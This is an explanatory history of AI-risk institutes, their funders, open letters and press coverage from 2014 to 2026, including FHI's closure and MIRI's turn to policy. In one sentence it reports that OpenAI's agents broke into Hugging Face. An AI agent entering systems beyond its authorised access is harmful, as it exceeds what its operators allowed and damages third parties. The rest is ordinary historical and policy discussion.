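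| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | Stuart Russell and colleagues | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy and others | Machines that stay under human control |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | None | The founding companies | Good practice in the AI industry |
| AI Now Institute, 2017 | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | New York University | Foundations and technology companies | Effects of AI on rights, work and fairness |

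Not all eight organisations warn about advanced AI risk. Only MIRI and the Berkeley centre have worked mainly on it. FHI, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dealt with dangers to humanity in general, with AI as a major interest. The Leverhulme Centre covers everything from today's software to superintelligence. AI Now studies the harm that existing systems do, and the Partnership on AI brings companies and charities together to agree on standards.

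MIRI began with nearly the opposite of its present purpose. Its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be a more moral one. Yudkowsky then looked into the matter and decided that he had been completely wrong. The institute changed direction around 2003, according to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). (Malo Bourgon is MIRI's chief executive.)

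FHI turned to AI gradually. In 2005, the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), a small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. They worked mostly on the ethics of improving human bodies and minds, partly because grants were available for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

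### How an institute reaches people it never speaks to

A university's name makes a strange idea easier to take seriously. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 had distrusted warnings from outside their field. An Oxford philosopher was also an outsider, but a newspaper editor or civil servant could invite him without looking foolish. FHI's members also published at AI conferences, because practitioners doubted that the subject contained any real science. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) credits these publications with helping to make technical work on AI safety respectable. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and warns readers that his history is not unbiased.

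Institutes also give reporters people with titles to interview and, better still, figures to quote. Katja Grace, with FHI's Owain Evans and others, began a project that became AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad was 5 per cent, a figure that is often quoted. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of an Oxford programme connected with FHI, calculated that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg says the claim is widely cited but that people misunderstood it.

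Staff who leave an institute take its ideas with them. Jan Leike spent time at FHI and then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers like those people have rated highly. Ough notes that every major language model now relies on this method. It is hard to classify as a success for safety, however, because it helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Leike later led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and then moved to Anthropic.

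Allan Dafoe's team, which studied how governments and companies should control AI, grew into the largest in FHI. In 2021 it left the university and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several junior researchers took temporary government posts advising on technology.

All of this takes years, and the public encounters the result second-hand, in a minister's speech or a company's safety policy. Surveys can't isolate the institutes' influence, because someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may have been influenced by a film or, indirectly, by an idea from an Oxford seminar.

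### Musk's ten million dollars

In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter from AI researchers, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 teams applied for grants, requesting nearly $100 million in total. On 1 July, FLI announced grants to 37 of them, totalling about $7 million over periods of up to three years. Malay Mail (2015) reported that $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, so Musk's share was a little under $6 million. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of his pledge for whatever looked most promising later.

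Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons, but the programme he paid for covered much more than dangers on that scale. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists some of the winners. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, would study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Three teams would work on machines that learn what people want by watching them, an approach close to the one Russell later set out in *Human Compatible*. Others planned to study AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons. In the announcement, Tegmark criticised the *Terminator* films for distracting people from the real issues.

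FHI was among the largest beneficiaries, and its researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. A £1 million grant went jointly to FHI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The field was evidently tiny if half of that grant could make such a difference.

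Musk's name brought attention that no academic could have attracted, though Ough observes that his enthusiasm later became a hazard to FHI's reputation.

### Why Open Philanthropy entered the field

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, distributes money that comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it was still a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains that the organisation became interested because the stakes might be enormous, few other donors were paying attention, and hardly any of the existing work came from experts in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

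GiveWell was puzzled that mainstream computer scientists had said so little about the risks of advanced AI. It looked for good arguments against preparing for them, consulted senior researchers, and found most of the objections unconvincing. It thought many critics were arguing against the idea of a machine with hostile emotions, when the actual worry was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal.

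GiveWell also reasoned that if the eminent scientists who signed the open letter really thought loss of control deserved research, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without much thought, GiveWell argued, then the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and someone should fund that work. This second argument supports funding research but gives no reason to believe that the danger is real.

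GiveWell had doubts about the timing. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, in which case later researchers, who would know what the machines looked like, might make the early work redundant. But building a field takes a long time, and many researchers in a survey by Bostrom and a colleague had given a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. GiveWell's scientific advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also thought that useful work could begin at once.

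GiveWell did not want a public campaign. It argued that advocating regulation would be premature because nobody yet understood the risks or the policies well enough. It also guessed that visible technical research would make regulation seem less necessary, since outsiders would see that computer scientists were handling the problem.

Open Philanthropy became the most important funder in the field within a few years. Sandberg records grants to FHI of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Between 2005 and 2016, the Martin School at Oxford, an insurance company and private donors had given FHI a total of a little over £4 million. Before the large grants, FHI's researchers had sometimes taken on less relevant projects to bring in money, including a study of how insurers model catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020.

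This concentration makes the institutes less independent than they look. In 2016 a journalist seeking comment in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley could have reached FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and MIRI, all of which had money from the same FLI programme. Tallinn, who made his fortune from the telephone service Skype, had co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge centre. The researchers had mostly reached their views before the money arrived, so there is little reason to think that donors bought their opinions. But the donors did decide which opinions were backed by a staff and an office, so agreement among three experts from such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among three who have never met.

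### How large the field became

GiveWell put FHI's budget for 2013 at about $1 million and MIRI's revenue for 2014 at $1,237,557. FHI spent much of its money on subjects other than AI risk, and the remaining organisations were new, so the whole field's budget was probably a couple of million dollars a year.

Sebastian Farquhar, who had worked on a joint project of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated that the world spent about $9 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2017. Ord used this figure in *The Precipice* and estimated that spending in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. The wide range suggests that even people at the centre of the field knew little about the total.

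Stephen McAleese, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2025, estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Over those three years, the number doing technical research doubled to roughly 600, while the number working on matters such as policy and public communication grew fivefold to about 500.

These totals depend on who counts as a safety researcher. A company employee who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers may think of her work as safety, product development, or both. Farquhar, Ord and McAleese belonged to the circles they were counting, which gave them good access to the organisations but also a particular idea of what belonged to the field. Their figures are decent evidence that the field grew fast from almost nothing, but they can't reliably show the exact rate.

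### Persuading a few people first

The institutes never published a joint plan, but most of them tried to convince researchers, funders and opinion leaders first. FLI's 2015 call for proposals invited applications for summer schools for AI students, and for short courses aimed at "journalists, policymakers, philanthropists and other opinion leaders". MIRI, by Bourgon's account, had spent most of its time on research and on reaching people who might do technical work themselves. FHI also wanted to reach the public, and its staff started a popular blog, Overcoming Bias. But FHI usually picked a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people and funders, and then moved on to something else.

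Starting with specialists made sense for several reasons. Only a few people could do the research, so a talk to forty suitable students might achieve more than a television interview. Public alarm could lead to clumsy laws, as GiveWell feared. Many academics also still sneered at the subject, so it needed respectable supporters before it could survive much publicity.

The approach worked well with its intended audience. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference on AI in January 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind, and the participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Russell gave the main address at an Oxford conference in 2013, three years before he opened his own centre. Bostrom spoke about AI at the United Nations in October 2015. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the British Parliament invited to present their work, though several specialised in pandemics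 or employment. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept building more capable systems, and the institutes' approach gave no one the power to stop them. Stopping them would take government action, and elected governments pay some attention to voters.

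The results of 2023 also raise the possibility that the institutes had misjudged the public. Bourgon writes that ordinary people and policymakers were more receptive to the argument than MIRI had expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". An earlier appeal might still have failed. By 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, but in 2015 they would have had to imagine anything like it.

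### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising money. As people left, nobody replaced them, and a large part of the £13.3 million grant stayed unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

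In the farewell statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation and says the paperwork for one small grant, which the donor and the university had already approved, took 308 emails. During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a forecasting project to the whole world and was offered money for it. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

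Oxford has given less detail. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and that it recognised FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

Other people who knew FHI thought it was partly to blame for the trouble. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member who became the founding director of the Cambridge centre, wrote that FHI had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Staff annoyed the university in small ways, such as travelling without risk assessments and leaving the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised him for neglecting relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set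 the institute back by about a year. FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change the world, whether or not a journal would publish them.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says that officials told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. The scandal cannot have started the quarrel, because the hiring freeze came more than two years earlier. It may still have reduced support for FHI when the institute needed it, although the evidence for that is only circumstantial. The Global Priorities Institute, also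 concerned with humanity's long-term future, was still operating in the same faculty in late 2024, which suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject.

The email scandal probably affected public awareness more than FHI's administrative problems did. Critics used the email against longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, which FHI had helped to develop. The scandal could damage longtermism's reputation because the idea had drawn credibility from the institute and its director. Oxford's student newspaper reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The research suffered less, since many of FHI's people had already moved to companies, government bodies and newer institutes.

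### MIRI turns to policy and the public

MIRI began to change course when its own research failed. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed", and the institute spent the next two years looking for something better. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT. They were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made it seem less likely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.

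Other events of 2023 made persuasion look more promising. In March, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Bourgon says it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hinton and another eminent AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, were also warning the public. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was, which Bourgon wouldn't have predicted a year earlier.

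In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, and it announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described an international agreement to hold back advanced AI "for a very long time" as the more hopeful prospect. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

MIRI's (2024) communications plan followed in May, with the heading "Shut it Down". Its main audience was policymakers and their advisers, particularly those with experience of national security. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians like to please voters. Nine years earlier, GiveWell had considered it premature to ask for any regulation.

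Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, arguing that plenty of other groups already made moderate requests, that audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have stopped listening to it, and that a mild message could never produce so drastic a policy. It added, without naming anyone, that many people at the moderate groups agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. MIRI acknowledged that it could not easily measure which channels worked, so it was trying newspaper articles, podcasts and interviews at once, and was considering a short book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out sixteen months later.

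One MIRI employee added a dissenting note to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research remained the institute's real strength. The employee thought MIRI would do more good by giving government scientists and company decision-makers better technical evidence than by offering the public philosophical arguments. A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical work. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team confirmed in a reply to a post by the forum user Roko that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before. A new team was studying the technical side of regulation, such as how a halt might work.

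American law allows a charity of MIRI's type only a modest amount of lobbying, so MIRI works with organisations that have more freedom to lobby. It also decided against organising protests, which it did not think it would be good at, and left them to groups that were already holding them.

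## Open letters, famous signatories and the press

MIRI chose to state its demand plainly, even if it might lose allies by doing so. Organisers of open letters can rarely do the same, because they need signatures from people who only partly agree with them.

A few people draft an open letter, often with comments from the signatories they most want. They gather the first signatures privately, then publish the letter with the most famous names at the top. Other people can usually sign after that. An editor would normally ignore a paragraph on AI policy from a small charity, but will run a story about one that a Nobel laureate or a prince has signed.

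The list of signatories can also make it easier for other experts to speak up, since a professor who expects ridicule from her colleagues can point to it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* notes in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers. The statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

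Anyone can type a famous name into an open letter's web form, so organisers have to check signatures. The Future of Life Institute (2016) confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

Each strong claim in an open letter reduces the number of people willing to sign it. A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched won't sign a statement that mentions it, and a company head will hesitate to sign a request to halt their own work. If organisers remove such claims, readers learn less about what the signatories believe. Organisers can also keep a strong claim about the risk but leave out demands for specific action, as they did in the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023.

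| Letter | Request | Extinction named? | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, robust and beneficial AI | More research on making AI safe and useful | No | AI researchers at first, eventually over 11,000 people | Musk's grant, within days |
| March 2023, pause | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No, but loss of control is | Over 1,100 at launch, later over 31,000; researchers and technology entrepreneurs | Hearings and official meetings, but no pause |
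| May 2023, one sentence | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Yes | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including heads of AI companies | The British prime minister said his government was looking at it carefully |
| October 2025, superintelligence | Prohibit it until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Only in the accompanying text | Over 700 at launch, later over 134,000; scientists, clergy, politicians, celebrities | No prohibition; a bill in Congress in September 2026 |
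| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for international tools to slow AI development if necessary | No | 1,134 on the first day, over 1,300 within a week; all staff of AI companies | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The support lost to strong wording is easier to see in who signed than in how many did. The October 2025 statement makes the strictest request but has by far the most signatures, because members of the public could sign it, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of AI companies. Both Yudkowsky and LeCun signed the mildly worded 2015 letter, although LeCun described the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". The announcement of the 2025 statement lists a retired admiral, two actors and several religious leaders, but no head of a leading AI company.

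### Stephen Hawking and the alien message

The press took up the subject in 2014, before any of these letters. On 1 May, The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI. They used the release of a Johnny Depp film to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

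They described self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as early results of an arms race in AI. They also repeated Good's argument that a machine could keep improving its own design. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

*We should take Skynet seriously*, a post on Wei's blog, reproduces the closing passage, in which aliens send a message saying they will arrive in a few decades and people reply that they will leave the lights on. Hawking and his colleagues complained that little serious research was being done outside four small institutes: FHI, MIRI, FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tegmark was president of FLI, and Russell has served on the advisory boards of both FLI and the Cambridge centre,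 so both men were partly recommending their own organisations.

Reporters were more interested in Hawking than in his co-authors. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* mentioned the other three only in the body of the story. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom's new book, Hawking and Musk had the media "buzzing". Critics soon pointed out that none of these three men was an AI researcher.

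### The Puerto Rico letter

About 70 researchers attended a three-day conference on AI safety that opened in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015. FLI and Tallinn paid for it (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months but invited no reporters, and afterwards it would not release a full list of participants. It wanted them to speak candidly, without worrying about being quoted.

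The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, and states that they "must do what we want them to do". Its only mention of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

Part of the letter's text came from the article in The Independent. Both contain the statement that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" and the same promise of huge benefits and an end to disease and poverty. But Hawking and his colleagues also warned in the article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The letter has no such warning. Tegmark co-wrote the article and was the contact for the letter, so the softening can't have been an accident.

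The stronger material went into a longer attached document on research priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the first version, with comments from Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis and MIRI's Muehlhauser, among others. The document began with near-term questions such as the economic effects of AI, and included a section on superintelligence.

The letter's mild wording attracted a wide range of signatories. Hinton, Bengio, the three founders of DeepMind and the head of the chip maker Nvidia all signed. So did AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, and both chairs of its sceptical 2009 panel. By the time AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures.

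The first headlines were much more dramatic than the letter itself. CNET's story, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, was titled *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The BBC presented the letter as a move to rein in AI research, which nobody had proposed. Some headlines were calmer, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* was a fair summary.

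### Complaints about the press and the famous

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) responded angrily to the coverage, accusing reporters of lying to their readers. It complained that they had read a document online, added old quotations from Musk and Hawking, and interviewed none of the researchers behind the document.

He interviewed two of them. Selman told him the letter was meant partly to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as mortgage company software that illegally searches an applicant's private data. Selman thought "a few people" might try to define the problem of runaway AI as a pure research question. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people.

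The writer's complaint about the headlines was fair, but his complaint about the reporters' choice of subject was weaker, as he partly conceded in a postscript. Musk had just announced his grant to FLI, with a video about disasters from which civilisation might not recover. The writer admitted that he might have underplayed how much FLI wanted to do about superintelligence. Reporters had misdescribed the letter, but they had correctly guessed what worried some of its organisers.

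Two months later, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) reported Bengio's fear that extreme claims would confuse the public and drive away investors and students. He also worried that "crazy people" who believed them might attack researchers. By 2023, Bengio was one of the best-known scientists warning of extinction.

In July, Edward Moore Geist, a researcher at Stanford, attacked the argument itself in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the journal known for its Doomsday Clock. He said that Bostrom's book offered "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that claims that machines could gain almost demonic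 powers needed extraordinary evidence, especially as AI researchers were still struggling with much more modest aims. That last point is much weaker now. But Geist agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the ethics and politics of AI seriously, so he disputed their reasons more than their immediate advice.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, mocked the warnings about AI. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award for 2015, named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. Musk was an odd choice, since he had helped to found OpenAI the month before. ITIF argued that frightening scenarios would make the public and politicians less willing to support AI research. Funding for AI grew enormously over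 the next decade, but the fear of a collapse was reasonable in 2015, since LeCun had written that hype had already "killed" the field four times.

### Replies from both camps

Articles disputing the warning often contrasted worried celebrities with calm researchers. Scott Alexander answered them in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He listed ten respected living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers, and added Good and Alan Turing, the founder of computer science. Shane Legg had written in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. Richard Sutton, a leading expert on how machines learn from trial and error, had told the Puerto Rico conference that such machines would not be under human control.

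The list refutes the claim that no real expert was concerned, but it can't show how many were, because Alexander had looked for names that supported his point. It also includes enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to replace people as their evolutionary heirs and welcomed the prospect. Alexander thanked people at MIRI and FLI for helping with the post, so he was not writing entirely as an outsider.

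Alexander also claimed that the two camps hardly disagreed. He wrote that sceptics and worried researchers both thought a few bright people should start work on the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. LeCun wanted panels on the ethics of AI even though he considered an uprising very unlikely. Horvitz, whom newspapers quoted as a voice of calm, had said that even a small chance of such an outcome justified some effort. Alexander admitted one serious disagreement, over whether people could wait until the danger was close or would by then have no time to act.

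He described 2015 well, but people agreed then only because no one was asking for much. Russell signed the mild letter that year and the call for a prohibition in 2025.

Dietterich and Horvitz gave the profession's reply that October in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They described five kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally, difficulties in sharing control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and society. An example of following instructions too literally is a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as fast as possible. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted colleagues to keep studying the loss of control even if the risk was very small and distant, but thought the nearer problems were more pressing.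 Yudkowsky, who had signed the same letter, would have reversed these priorities.

The quarrel over what experts believed continued into 2016. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, another signatory of the 2015 letter, complained about headlines such as Newsweek's "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out". He blamed comments from Musk and Hawking, which he attributed to Bostrom's influence, and cited his own survey. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, said his survey hadn't asked about danger.

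The reply cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. This is good evidence against Etzioni's headline but weaker evidence about extinction, because the figure combines "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes.

### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a much stronger letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also raised propaganda and lost jobs, which gave people who doubted the larger danger a reason to sign.

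Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch and opened its story with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which explained that a pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on sale. The letter had already said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

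No laboratory paused in response. Six months later the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. FLI pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. But the EU had been working on that law since 2021, and GPT-4 would have worried officials even without the letter. Gary Marcus, who had signed, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". In 2025 the AI news site The Decoder reported that the letter had caused debate but had not affected the industry's pace.

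The Center for AI Safety published its single sentence on 30 May. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested that one sentence would attract broader agreement than a letter. Signatories could support it without agreeing on how a catastrophe might happen, how likely it was, or what anyone should do. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed, as did more than a hundred professors of AI and both chairs of the 2009 panel. Signing was a large change for Selman, who in 2015 had called superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us". The sentence was easy to reuse in opinion polls.

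### A prohibition, then a request for brakes

FLI's October 2025 statement opened with its demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presented signatories from across American politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement doesn't describe what superintelligence might do, but the text around it lists extinction alongside unemployment and lost liberties, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

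Russell, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Headline writers ignored the distinction and led with the famous names, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Prince Harry is not an AI expert, but he can bring the subject to people who wouldn't read about a computer scientist.

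*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No celebrities from outside the industry signed it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 initial signatories worked for companies building advanced models. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and legal tools for slowing development.

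The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), gave the opposite impression. A headline had also gone further than a carefully drafted letter in 2015.

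thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the letter as close to the best available balance between how much a text says and who will sign it. The writer singled out the word "pacing", which sounds milder than "pause", and the decision not to spell out the threat. Soares called the result "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because the public could take it to mean today's hacking incidents while signatories privately meant the end of humanity.

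The signatories' comments support him. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed the same text but was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences.

The signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to one count in the newsletter. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and several research leaders signed, so the letter is strong evidence of concern among that group. It is a poor guide to what other employees think, because many may never have been asked to sign.

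### Why company leaders sign

Some critics think that company leaders sign such warnings to advertise, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that may appeal to investors. Others suspect that large companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford, or that a signatory just wants a competitor to stop.

Competitive motives are easiest to suspect in the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Emad Mostaque, who also signed, ran Stability AI. Both stood to gain if OpenAI paused development for six months.

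Companies can also influence a letter's text. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said this openly, but a company that future rules would restrict had still helped word the request for them. Willison (2026) describes another industry letter from that July, on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign it. Its chief executive warned of the danger from models in the wrong hands, a position that matched both his stated fears and his company's business.

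The dates count against the theory that warnings about AI are advertising. Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligence in his dissertation, before he co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of their sale to Google in 2014, though this demand may have made the negotiation harder. In 2015 Bengio expected talk of extinction to drive investors away, the opposite of what the theory assumes. Many signatories also had no AI company to advertise. Hinton left Google in the month of the extinction statement so that he could speak freely.

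Critics also ask why anyone who believed the warning would keep building the technology. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would take its customers and the danger would remain. An honest chief executive in this position might well keep building and ask the government to restrain everyone at once, but so might a cynical one, so signing while building proves little about whether a signatory is sincere. When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed, he gave another reason to involve the government: companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law.

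Self-interest probably explains what company leaders ask for better than it explains why they are worried. They signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing and a request for tools that governments might never use. They aren't on FLI's list of notable supporters of a prohibition, although they may sincerely have thought one unwise.

A desire for publicity is a less convincing explanation for why ordinary employees signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the first-day list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. These anonymous signatories may own shares in their companies, but they gained no fame by signing, and their anonymity suggests that some saw a risk in it.

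## Campaign groups, protests and paid video

Campaign groups on advanced AI risk try to win over people who are not widely known, such as backbench politicians, commuters and subscribers to a science channel, whereas open letters rely on well-known signatories. Most of these groups started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Why the groups came late

They came late partly because most people who worried about AI had chosen, like the institutes, to persuade specialists first. They also feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and OpenAI's history made that fear look reasonable. (Normies is internet slang for ordinary people.)

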